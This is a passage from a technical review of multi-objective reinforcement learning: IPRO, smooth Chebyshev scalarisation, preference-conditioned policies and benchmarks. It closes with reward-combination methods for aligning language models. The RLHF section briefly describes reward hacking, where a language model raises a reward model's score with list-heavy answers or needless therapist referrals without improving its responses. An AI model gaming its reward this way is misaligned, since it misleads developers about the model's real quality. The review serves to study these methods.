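A randomised policy takes each action in each state with a certain discounted frequency. The return vector is a linear function of these frequencies, and the attainable frequencies form a convex set. Maximising the sum under constraints is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Röpke points out that when the environment is finite and fully known, a linear program could provide an exact oracle with no tolerance. The thesis doesn't pursue this because it would exclude environments that an agent must learn by trial and error.

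The augmented Chebyshev function also works well here because it is concave. Maximising it over a convex set gives a convex decision process, in which every local maximum is also global. Röpke and colleagues cite one method that adjusts the policy directly and provably reaches the global maximum, and another that reaches it through repeated runs of ordinary reinforcement learning.

For finite, known environments, the constrained oracle and the limit on queries together guarantee an approximate front of randomised policies in polynomial time, as long as the number of objectives is fixed. IPRO is least needed in this setting, because randomising makes the front convex and weighted sums can then reach every corner of it. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) uses this simpler shape to compute the exact front for problems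 that count the long-run average cost instead of a discounted total. It shows that the front consists of flat pieces whose corners are deterministic policies, and that neighbouring corners differ in what the agent does in exactly one state. A formula gives the mixture for any point on an edge between two corners, so finding the exact front doesn't require a search by queries.

IPRO is mainly meant to find deterministic policies, which Röpke and colleagues consider preferable where people must be able to understand and check decisions, such as in medical treatment. Constrained problems become NP-complete if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Even if a deterministic policy may use memory, finding a Pareto optimal one that beats a given reference point is NP-hard. The limit on the number of queries still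 holds, but a single query may take impractically long.

Memory lets a deterministic agent compromise between objectives. Röpke and colleagues describe an agent that can either collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3), and returns to the same state each time. Without memory, a deterministic agent must always choose the same action, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it earns either (30, 0) or (0, 30). An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two and earn about (15.8, 14.2).

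### Three learning algorithms as oracles

For their experiments, Röpke and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms to maximise the augmented Chebyshev function. They divided each surplus by the width of the box on that objective, so that no objective would dominate just because of its units. They also added the agent's accrued reward to its observations to serve as its memory.

The first algorithm, a deep Q-network (DQN), is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The modified network predicts a vector of future returns for each action. The agent adds each prediction to its accrued reward, scores the totals and takes the action with the highest score. Röpke and colleagues acknowledge that the score should apply to average returns, whereas the agent has only the accrued reward from its current run. When outcomes are random, it can therefore fail in the same way as the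 agents in Space Traders.

The other two, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train one network to choose actions and another to estimate returns. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update. Röpke and colleagues make both follow the slope of the score:

change in score = sum over objectives of (slope of the score × change in return)

In effect, the agent improves a weighted sum whose weights depend on its current results. When the objectives have equal scales, the augmented Chebyshev function puts a weight of 1 + ρ on the objective with the smallest surplus and ρ on each of the others. An agent that drives like A therefore works almost entirely on safety until its safety surplus reaches its speed surplus.

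A2C and PPO learn randomised policies. To make them deterministic, Röpke and colleagues always take the most probable action during evaluation. They report that training usually ends with an almost deterministic policy. When it doesn't, the conversion can greatly change the result. For example, an agent that behaves like A on 51% of runs and like D on the rest averages about (5.6, 5.4), but if it always takes the more probable option, it always behaves like A, with a safety of 1.

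Training a new network for every query would be wasteful, so IPRO gives its networks the reference point as an additional input and reuses them throughout the search. In most of the experiments, the networks were first trained on randomly chosen reference points.

### Where practice departs from the theorems

The experiments don't meet the conditions of the proofs for the approximate oracle, which require a tolerance large enough to make up for the blurred boundary. Röpke and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 or 0.1, which blurs the boundary, but used a tolerance of 0 on one task and 10⁻¹⁵ on the other two.

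The delivery example shows how this can make IPRO miss a policy. For the query (4, 4) with ρ = 0.1 and no shift, B scores 0.2. A new policy that exceeds (4, 4) by the same amount x on both objectives scores 1.2x, which is lower than B's score whenever x is less than 1/6. The oracle then returns B, which lies outside the queried region, instead of the new policy.

Such a small tolerance also makes the limit on queries too high to be useful. For Minecart, one of the three test tasks, the formula gives a limit of about 10³³ queries.

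Röpke and colleagues also set the boxes by hand from known or theoretical extremes, arguing that ordinary reinforcement learning could have found them. The training they report therefore does not include finding the boxes.

The most important departure is that a neural network may fail to find the best policy. IPRO is designed to correct such mistakes by backtracking. Suppose a poorly trained agent answers the query (1, 1) with a policy worth (3, 3). IPRO then wrongly rules out any policy that beats this one on both objectives. Later, the query (1, 3) returns C (4, 6), which is better on both. IPRO goes back to the query (1, 1), records C as its answer, and replays the later queries, keeping as many of their results as it can.

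This works only if a later result contradicts the mistake. If the agent had found nothing at (1, 1), IPRO would have closed the whole box, ended the search with only A and D, and reported a gap of zero. The gap is a guarantee only if every failed query really has no solution, which none of the three learning algorithms can prove.

### The experiments

Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with three other methods on three tasks, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) trains one network to produce whatever return vector the user requests, and was designed for deterministic environments. GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning rely on weighted sums. To make the comparison fairer, they kept every good policy found by the three other methods during training.

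The table shows the average error of the final front, meaning how far a method's policies would have to shift to cover every Pareto optimal policy it missed. Lower is better. Since the true front isn't known for every task, the researchers estimated it by pooling the final results of all methods.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
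| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, where the front bends inwards, IPRO with PPO or DQN found the complete front in all five runs, and so did PCN. The methods based on weighted sums did much worse, as theory predicts. Envelope Q-learning's results also varied greatly between runs.

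In Minecart, the agent has three objectives: to collect as much as it can of two kinds of ore and to save fuel. Outcomes are partly random. The task was designed to have a convex Pareto front, which suits weighted sums, and both weighted-sum methods had smaller errors than any version of IPRO. IPRO with DQN had the largest error, which Röpke and colleagues suggest may be due to their ad hoc adaptation of DQN.

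A second measure gave a different ranking. Röpke and colleagues simulated many users, each with a randomly drawn utility function over return vectors, and recorded the largest loss any of them would suffer from choosing from the method's front instead of the true one. On this measure, IPRO with A2C or PPO did best on Minecart. The random utility functions tend to describe cautious users, so the result may not hold for users who like extremes. The error in the table also has a weakness, because it treats a unit of ore and a unit of fuel as equal, although ore spans about 2.5 units and fuel spans 200.

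In MO-Reacher, a robot arm must get close to four balls arranged in a circle, with one objective per ball. IPRO with A2C had an error of 2.84, a third of the best competing method's, even though the front has few non-convex regions. IPRO with DQN did far worse, at 15.02. MO-Reacher is deterministic, so the mismatch between single runs and averages can't explain DQN's higher error.

IPRO's main drawback is its training time, because it learns one policy per query while the methods it was compared with learn many at once. It generally needed more experience than PCN on Deep Sea Treasure and more than all the other methods on MO-Reacher. On Minecart, its front was still improving after ten million steps. The published learning curves understate the training required because they leave out the practice phase. A failed query uses as much training as a successful one, and in the delivery example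 three of the five queries failed.

In this comparison, IPRO with A2C was at or near the top on all three tasks, while each rival did badly on at least one. IPRO's users didn't need to know the shape of the front or whether the task involved chance. An engineer who knows that the front is convex can get a better result with less training by using weighted sums.

### Letting the user choose the next query

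Mapping the whole front is wasteful if the user is interested in only one part of it. Speziali, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning*, therefore let the user steer the search. They worked with the city of Amsterdam on a route planner for people with limited mobility, who may care about narrow pavements or the number of crossings as well as distance. In interviews, people with limited mobility said they wouldn't answer more than a couple of rounds of questions and would often just take a satisfactory route, much as Simon described in 1955.

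The program shows one route, and the user names an objective to improve, such as fewer crossings. The program then picks an open corner that guarantees an improvement on that objective, runs the oracle and shows the new route next to the old one. The user keeps the better route and can ask for another improvement. In the delivery example, a user who sees B and wants more safety would trigger the query (1, 4) and get C. The program would never need to run the query (6, 1).

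Speziali and colleagues compared this guided search with a method that learns a model of the user's preferences from pairwise comparisons and needs the complete front before the first question. On two artificial fronts of 30 options each, with 300 simulated users, the guided search found better options in the first few rounds, but the other method then caught up.

They then tested both on a real pair of locations in Amsterdam with 50 simulated users. The Pareto front had seven routes, ranging from 568 metres with eight crossings to 1,335 metres with two. Calculating all seven took 70 seconds, whereas the guided search took an average of 4.7 seconds per route. The guided search again did better in the early rounds.

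The interviews shaped the design, but the tests used only simulated users, who chose according to a formula with a little random noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can tell which objective they want to improve, or whether they would be happy with the result of a few such steps. The short waiting time also depends on having a map, which lets the oracle search for a route instead of learning one by trial and error. An agent that must learn from experience would need a new training run for every request, unless a single network had already learned to respond to many preferences.

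## 2024 to 2026: smooth functions and one network for many preferences

A single network can handle many preferences if it receives the preference as an input. But neural networks are hard to train on the smallest surplus, so recent work first replaces this minimum with a smooth approximation.

### Why a minimum is awkward for training

A neural network learns by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to its parameters raises the score fastest. When the score is the smallest surplus, only the worst objective affects the gradient, and the gradient changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst.

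Suppose the delivery agent can mix policies A and D, so that speed and safety always add up to 11, and the reference point is (0, 0). The best mixture is (5.5, 5.5). At (5.6, 5.4), the gradient depends only on safety. If the next step shifts 0.3 points from speed to safety, the agent lands on (5.3, 5.7), where the gradient depends only on speed, and the following step shifts points back to speed. The agent keeps jumping across the best mixture unless its steps shrink.

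Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, quantify how much kinks in the score slow optimisation. Even on well-behaved convex problems, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps if the score has kinks, but only 1/ε if it is smooth. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with kinks and 100 without. *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning* also reports oscillation and stagnation, but changes the training algorithm instead of smoothing the minimum.

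### A soft minimum

Lin and colleagues' remedy is the smooth Chebyshev function. Written for surpluses u₁, u₂ and so on, it is

s = −μ × ln(exp(−u₁/μ) + exp(−u₂/μ) + …)

The smallest surplus produces the largest exponential and so dominates the sum, but the others still contribute a little. The smoothing parameter μ determines how much. Each surplus may first be multiplied by a weight. For the request (3, 2) with both weights set to 1, the five policies score as follows.

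| Policy | Surpluses | Smallest surplus | Smooth score at μ = 1 | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, −1 | −1 | −1.00 | 3 |
| B | 3, 2 | 2 | 1.69 | 2.5 |
| C | 1, 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| D | −2, 8 | −2 | −2.00 | 3 |
| E | 3, 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 2 |

B's score, for example, is −ln(e⁻³ + e⁻²) = −ln(0.185), or 1.69.

As μ shrinks, the score approaches the smallest surplus. Lin and colleagues show that the score is never above the smallest surplus and at most μ ln d below it, where d is the number of objectives. As μ grows, the ranking approaches that of the average surplus, which is a weighted sum. At μ = 20, A already ranks above B, although A misses the safety level. A large μ therefore brings back the weighted sum's problem with inward-bending fronts, while a very small μ brings back the kink.

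The agent learns from the slope of the score, which divides the signal between speed and safety. At B, speed receives 27% of the signal and safety 73%, whereas the minimum would give safety all of it. At (5.6, 5.4) in the earlier example, with the reference point (0, 0), the shares are 45% and 55%. The two pulls nearly cancel, so the step shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.03 and the agent settles near the best mixture.

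The score rises with every objective, so a dominated policy can never have the highest score. Qiu and colleagues, who brought the function to reinforcement learning, prove that the highest-scoring policy is Pareto optimal when all objectives have positive weights. A policy that is only weakly Pareto optimal can score highest only if some weight is zero.

### How far the winner can miss a level

The score at the reference point is no longer zero. Every surplus there is zero, so the sum contains d ones and the score is −μ ln d. Adding μ ln d to every score would bring the reference point's score back to zero without changing the ranking.

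Now suppose a return vector scores at least as well as the reference point:

1. Its sum of exponentials is then at most d.
2. All the terms are positive, so no single term can exceed d.
3. For each objective, exp(−u/μ) ≤ d, which means that the shortfall −u is at most μ ln d.

With μ = 1, the limit is 0.69 points for two objectives and 2.3 for ten. The limit applies to scaled units, so if an objective has a weight of 0.1, its real shortfall can be ten times as large.

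This gives the operator a guarantee when some policy meets the whole request. That policy scores at least as well as the reference point, so the best-scoring policy does too, and the best-scoring policy therefore misses no requested level by more than μ ln d, however well it does on the other objectives. The augmented Chebyshev function has no such limit. With ρ = 0.05, its exchange rate is 21 to 1, so a surplus of 210 on one objective makes up for a shortfall of 10 on another.

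A policy that misses a requested level can still be selected within the limit. In the earlier example with the request (5, 3.95), policy F (16, 3.9) falls 0.05 short on safety, while policy B meets both levels. F is still selected at μ = 1, but B is selected at μ = 0.5.

Smoothing also makes the operator's control less exact. Suppose the operator asks for (4, 6), which is what C provides, and a new policy H provides (4.5, 5.7). Maximising the smallest surplus selects C. At μ = 1, the smooth function gives C −0.693 and H −0.671, so the operator gets H. The operator could get C by asking for (4, 8) instead. Wierzbicki's result that a user can obtain any Pareto optimal outcome by requesting it no longer holds exactly, and the user may have to ask for more than they want.

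### The smooth functions of 1988

Decision-support software had met the same problem long before. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki found that optimisers for smooth problems were more reliable than those that could handle kinks, and proposed

s = 1 − (average of xᵏ)^(1/k)

where x is calculated for each objective as

x = (upper bound − result) / (upper bound − requested level)

A result at the requested level gives x = 1, so the reference point scores zero. As k grows, the score approaches the smallest rescaled surplus. The experiments used values of k from 4 to 8 because larger ones made the optimisation numerically difficult. A small μ causes the same difficulty.

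The three-step argument works here too. If a return vector scores at least zero, no x can exceed d^(1/k). With two objectives, the shortfall is therefore at most 19% (k = 4) or 9% (k = 8) of the distance between the requested level and the upper bound. For a safety level of 2 and an upper bound of 11, the shortfall is at most 1.7 points at k = 4 and 0.8 points at k = 8.

Lewandowski and Wierzbicki had to relax their definition of order approximation to admit such functions. The original definition requires a boundary with a sharp corner at the reference point, which a smooth function can't have. Close to that point, a smooth function behaves like a weighted sum, so a surplus of 0.1 can offset a shortfall of 0.09. The relaxed definition requires only that the allowed shortfall shrink to zero as the outcome approaches the reference point. The 2024 function also satisfies this definition once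 μ ln d is added.

In the 1988 version, the user moved the reference point, whereas Lin and colleagues fix it at the ideal point or just beyond it and let the user change the weights.

### One network for every preference

A preference-conditioned network receives the preference weights alongside its observations. During training, the program repeatedly draws new random weights, gives them to the agent and uses them to score the results. Afterwards, the user can enter any weights and get a policy without retraining.

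This relies on similar preferences leading to similar behaviour, so that training on one set of weights improves performance on nearby ones. Weighted sums can badly violate this assumption, as in the jump from D to A when the weight on speed passes one half. The output of an ordinary neural network changes continuously with its input, so it can only approximate such a jump with a gradual transition.

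Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that the smooth Chebyshev function removes the jump. Their results cover average returns in finite environments where the agent may randomise:

- Each set of positive weights leads to exactly one best return vector, and it is Pareto optimal.
- Every Pareto optimal return vector is the best one for some set of weights.
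- As long as no weight falls below a fixed minimum, a small change in the weights causes at most a proportionally small change in the return vector.

The first result follows from the shape of the function. If two different return vectors tied for best, the agent could score higher than either by mixing the policies that produce them. This fails only if the vectors' weighted surpluses differ by the same amount on every objective, but then one vector would be better on every objective and the two couldn't tie.

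The delivery example has an exact solution. With the reference point (10, 10), μ = 1 and a weight of w on speed, the agent should follow A with probability

p = w + ln(w / (1 − w)) / 9

or with probability 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 now changes the average speed from 5.37 to 5.63. Under the weighted sum, the same change took it from 1 to 10.

The proofs don't extend to deterministic policies. Without mixing, B and C tie exactly when the weights are equal, and a small change in the weights switches the agent from one to the other.

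Qiu and colleagues offer another way to handle many preferences, also for randomised policies in finite environments. Their agent first explores without being given a preference and stores what it observes. It can then compute policies for any number of preferences without exploring again.

### From the proof to a trained network

Kubo and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly turns the problem into one with a single reward. In each round, it calculates the gradient of the score at the policy's current return vector, uses the gradient to weight the objectives' rewards and add them into one, and improves the policy on that reward with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy. After k rounds, the remaining error in the score is at most proportional to 1/k.

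In a small test with four states and 100 sets of weights, weighted sums found only the corners of the front, while the new algorithm found solutions spread along the front. The researchers then built two neural versions: CMDPI, which keeps the penalty, and the simpler PCSAC. They compared these with four other methods on eight standard tasks with discrete actions, using eight random seeds. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 6.

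| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.75 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 | 4.75 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 | 2.38 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.62 |
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 | 3.25 |

CMDPI clearly leads on hypervolume. On expected utility, which averages how well the policies serve different preferences, its lead is smaller than the margins of error, which are about 0.5. CAPQL, which uses a weighted sum with a bonus for random behaviour, matches PCSAC on expected utility and CMDPI on spacing.

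The researchers didn't run CMDPI on eight further tasks with continuous actions because its penalty is hard to implement stably there. PCSAC tied for first on hypervolume among model-free methods, with a rank of 2.00 to CAPQL's 2.75. But CAPQL's solutions were more evenly spaced.

The neural versions also depart from the theory. The proof evaluates the slope at the average return from the start of the task, whereas the networks evaluate it at the future returns they predict from states stored in memory. These predictions leave out rewards already earned, which can make the agent favour the wrong objective late in a run, as in Chebyshev Q-learning.

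### GraphAllocBench

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 19 test problems built around a simulated city that must divide limited resources among competing demands. At each step the agent adds or removes one unit of production, or does nothing. The designers can create fronts with gaps, bends and sudden jumps by choosing the formulas for the objectives.

Their own agent uses PPO. It takes the current allocation and the weights as inputs, and its reward is the smooth Chebyshev function. They also tried the ordinary Chebyshev function and found the smooth one the most robust on strongly inward-bending fronts. Scoring every step separately is less of a problem here than in most tasks, because each step's objective values describe the whole current allocation rather than an addition to a running total.

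Hypervolumes were compared on the 16 problems whose true front could be computed. Pareto Set Learning, a rival method, beat the smooth Chebyshev agent on 11 of them, for example by 0.887 to 0.696 on a problem with oscillating objectives. The smooth Chebyshev agent had the best result on the other five, including the two hardest, where it reached only 0.28 and 0.30 of the possible hypervolume. Envelope Q-learning, which relies on weighted sums, came first on one problem with randomly generated objectives, scoring 0.692 against the smooth Chebyshev agent's 0.516. The algorithms differ in much more than their scoring, so these results don't isolate the effect of the smooth function.

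Jiang and colleagues also measured the share of a network's answers that none of its other answers dominated. In theory, every answer should be Pareto optimal when the weights are positive. On one problem, their agent reached 97% of the possible hypervolume, but only 21% of its answers were undominated. A user who enters a single set of weights could easily get a dominated answer.

For three larger problems, with 100 resources and 100 demands, a network designed for graphs replaced the standard one. The better of two graph designs raised hypervolume to about 3.5 to 4.3 times the standard network's value, although the new network followed the stated weights less closely.

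### Adjusting the smoothness during training

Choosing μ is difficult because the best value may change as the agent learns. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) presents PASTA, an algorithm that adjusts μ during training. PASTA starts with a large μ and gradually lowers it. It also calculates a separate gradient for each objective and measures the share of gradient pairs that point in opposing directions. When that share exceeds 40%, PASTA raises μ again, making the score more like a weighted sum until the conflict subsides.

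PASTA also uses gradient projection, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. Its critic, the part of the network that predicts returns, has a separate output for each objective. Training gives more weight to the outputs for objectives that matter most to the smooth score, but with three objectives, each gets at least 5% of the weight.

The main test used a wheeled robot that had to find objects, explore an area and avoid exposure. Murillo-González and colleagues trained it in simulation, with eight sets of weights and five random seeds, and then ran it outdoors. The first six rows of the table compare complete methods, and the last three show PASTA with one feature changed.

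| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Chebyshev | 0.122 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 1 | 0.187 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 10 | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |
| PASTA with μ fixed at 5 | 0.290 |
| PASTA that ignores conflicts when setting μ | 0.295 |
| PASTA without gradient projection | 0.187 |

Murillo-González and colleagues report that PASTA improved on the best other method by 45.5%. But smoothing alone did no better than a weighted sum, and without gradient projection PASTA did worse than the weighted sum. Adjusting μ added almost nothing to the average once the other features were in place. The researchers argue that the adaptive version is still more dependable, because fixing μ at 5 was the worst of all the settings for some preferences.

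The formulas may explain why μ mattered so little. As written, the policy update adds the projected gradients of all objectives with equal weight, so the smooth score influences the policy only through the critic. The formula for the critic's attention also omits the preference weight, which is part of the true slope for each objective.

PASTA trains a new policy for each set of weights. Its authors leave a preference-conditioned version to future work.

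### The weights vary and the reference point stays put

In all three projects the user controls only the weights and cannot request target values, such as a speed of 6 and a safety of 5. PASTA rescales the returns to between 0 and 1 and places the reference point just above 1. Kubo and colleagues use an upper limit estimated from data as the reference point, and Jiang and colleagues use the best values seen so far, as the Chebyshev Q-learning agent of 2013 did.

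A user can still reach that outcome but has to search for the right weights. For mixtures of A and D, the formula above requires a weight of about 0.54 on speed when μ is 1, while the ordinary Chebyshev function requires 0.56. If an engineer changes μ, the user has to search again.

Trying evenly spaced weights is inefficient because different weights can give the same outcome. Of eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the two lowest both give D and the two highest both give A. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem, mainly for weighted sums with two objectives. Its method measures how far the outcome moves along the front as the weight changes, then picks weights that space the outcomes evenly. This gives the user a better set of outcomes to choose from, but still no way to specify a desired level for an objective.

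The smooth function works with any reference point, and a network could take one as input, as the networks in IPRO do. Some of the levels could also be turned into constraints. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) applies the smooth Chebyshev function only to policies that satisfy given safety constraints. Among these policies, the weights still control the outcome and can reach the whole front. The method also aims to keep every policy the agent tries during training within the constraints. An operator with a legal minimum for safety could enforce it this way and use the weights for everything else.

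## 2024 to 2026: reference levels in the rewards of language models

Companies that train chatbots have a problem much like the delivery operator's. They want a language model, the neural network that writes the responses, to be helpful without being harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Developers often train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and add their scores, sometimes with weights. Suppose one response scores 6 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for each. Both get a total reward of 2, although the first may be dangerous.

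Adding rewards together also encourages the language model to keep increasing a reward that is already high. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to raise the reward model's score without improving the response.

### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each reward with a reference level before adding:

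s = ln σ(r₁ − z₁) + ln σ(r₂ − z₂) + …

Each r is one of the response's rewards, and each z is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from the usual way of training reward models, which treats σ(r₁ − z₁) as the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference, for example because it is more helpful. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently for any given response, the product of the two probabilities is the chance that the response beats the reference on both. The score s is the logarithm of that product. With both reference levels at 0, the dangerous response above scores −4.02 and the balanced one −0.63.

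The score levels off above the reference. Raising a reward from 3 below the reference to 1 below adds 1.74 to the score, but raising it from 1 above to 3 above adds only 0.26. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. In a typical setting, training on the raw reward multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by ten. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01, which seems sensible because a reward model can hardly distinguish two such responses.

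The reference has to depend on the prompt, because reward models learn only the differences between responses to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference responses. A refusal is too low a standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the original model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference. Using a reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward.

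### More balanced responses

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on conversations from a public dataset. In the experiments with a single reward, training on the log-sigmoid gave better results than training on the raw reward at every distance from the original model, according to two AI judges. It also reduced two known ways of exploiting the reward. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to turn their answers into lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to consult a therapist or another professional.

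They then combined the two rewards and compared the result with the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both rewards. The log-sigmoid produced more successes, both after RLHF and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 responses from the original model. Its responses often had similar scores on the two rewards, while those chosen by the weighted sum often scored much higher on one.

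The log-sigmoid did better even when the trained model had changed little and had few opportunities for reward hacking, so the researchers attribute its advantage to the balancing effect. The measure of success favours their method, though, because it requires adequate results on both rewards, which the log-sigmoid is designed to produce. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

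### A relative of achievement functions

The log-sigmoid score rises with every reward, so a response with the highest score is always Pareto optimal. It also limits how far such a response can fall below the reference on any one reward. Let d be the number of rewards and x the surplus on one of them:

1. A response that matches the reference on every reward has a probability of ½ for each, so it scores −d ln 2.
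2. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a large surplus on one reward cannot add anything to make up for a loss on another. To score at least −d ln 2 in total, a response needs ln σ(x) ≥ −d ln 2 on every reward.
3. This means that σ(x) ≥ 1/2ᵈ, or 1 + e⁻ˣ ≤ 2ᵈ. The shortfall −x is therefore at most ln(2ᵈ − 1).

The limit is 1.10 for two rewards and 1.95 for three. With two rewards, a response that scores as well as the reference must have at least a one-in-four chance of beating it on each reward. The protection weakens as rewards are added. With ten, the limit is 6.93, compared with 2.3 for the soft minimum at μ = 1.

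The score ranks responses differently depending on where the reference lies. When rewards are well above the reference, ln σ(x) is close to −e⁻ˣ, which gives almost the same ranking as the soft minimum at μ = 1, so the smallest surplus matters most. When rewards are well below it, ln σ(x) is close to x, so the score is approximately the sum of the surpluses.

A reference set too high therefore brings back the problems of the weighted sum. In the delivery example, the log-sigmoid selects the balanced policy C for the request (7, 8), as the smallest surplus does. But if the reference is the ideal point, (10, 10), the extreme policies A and D score higher (−9.69) than the balanced policies B and C (−10.02). Chebyshev methods commonly put the reference at or beyond the ideal point, but doing so here would stop the log-sigmoid from favouring balanced policies. Wang and colleagues recommend a level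 that is good but within the model's reach.

They use no weights. The reference levels set priorities as well as standards, because lowering the reference for one reward makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others.

RLHF scores each response before averaging, so this is an ESR method. A model that answers recklessly half the time and refuses the other half gets no credit for being balanced on average. The agent doesn't need to track accrued rewards, because the reward models score only the finished response. However, the limit on shortfalls applies when comparing individual responses. RLHF also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so the trained model can still produce responses that fall further short.

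### A transformation from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value a good. The first piece of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person, and each further piece is worth less. In the version that worked best in their tests, a reward r with threshold τ becomes

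β × (r − τ) if r is at or below τ

ln(1 + r − τ) if r is above τ

The penalty factor β increases the penalty for shortfalls, and the logarithm reduces the effect of further gains above the threshold. Like an achievement function, the transformed reward is zero at the requested level.

The researchers trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, transforming only the harmlessness reward (β = 2, τ = 0), and compared it with one trained on the plain sum of the rewards. A larger Gemma model, acting as the judge, chose the new model in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, excluding ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the harmlessness figure drops to 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties.

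The penalty mattered more than the levelling off. With β = 1, the model became much less helpful because it often avoided answering. Without the levelling off, it became slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful.

In this experiment, helpfulness could still make up for any amount of harm. With β = 2, a response that falls 5 below the harmlessness threshold loses 10 points, which it can recover with 10 extra points of helpfulness. If the developers had transformed both rewards, it would need a helpfulness surplus of about 22,000. A large enough surplus could still offset any shortfall, because a logarithm grows without limit. The general formula has a curvature parameter γ, which is 1 above. If γ is greater than 1, each transformed reward has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1), which limits the shortfall. With two rewards, β = 2 and γ = 2, a response that scores at least as well overall as one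 exactly at both thresholds can fall at most 0.5 short on either.

### How much the choice of function helps

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared their own method with nine existing ways of combining objectives, including the weighted sum and the smooth Chebyshev function. They did not test the log-sigmoid or the Inada-inspired transformation. In one set of experiments, they trained three small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly.

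On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, final accuracy was 0.54 when accuracy was the only objective and 0.36 when the researchers added up all three objectives. Smooth Chebyshev reached 0.44, but its responses were three to four times as long as those of the researchers' own method, which reached 0.42. Accuracy under Smooth Chebyshev also fell by at least 0.10 from its peak during training. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same training improved all three objectives under eight of the ten methods, and only the weighted sum sacrificed accuracy. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of function did. Across the three models, accuracy declined markedly in 19 of 30 runs, and 18 of these were on the two Qwen2.5 models.

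Lu and Jiang explain part of the problem with a covariance rule. A small training step improves an objective if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. Easy objectives can dominate the combined score, leaving it only weakly related to a harder one. A reward that levels off should help, because once the easy objectives have passed their reference levels, most of the remaining variation in the score comes from the hard one. But the rule applies to only one step. On a summarisation task, coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05, even though it was negatively related to the combined score on only about 2% of prompts.

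One of the nine methods, PAMA, uses neither target levels nor weights chosen by a person. Introduced in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025), it calculates the mix of objectives itself. It takes the advantage on each objective, meaning how far a response exceeds the model's expected performance, and replaces negative advantages with zero. According to the paper's formula, the combined advantage is then the smallest of these values. PAMA thus comes close to maximising the smallest surplus, with the model's own expected performance as the reference point.

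He and Maghsudi prove, under certain assumptions, that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective at once. The resulting model may not be Pareto optimal, and the user can't choose which point PAMA reaches. In Lu and Jiang's tests, PAMA failed to learn on both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One possible reason is that the model learns from a response only if the response does better than expected on every objective.

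### Models that take a preference in the prompt

All the methods described so far fix one trade-off for every user. A steerable language model instead takes a preference vector, such as 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness, at the start of the prompt.

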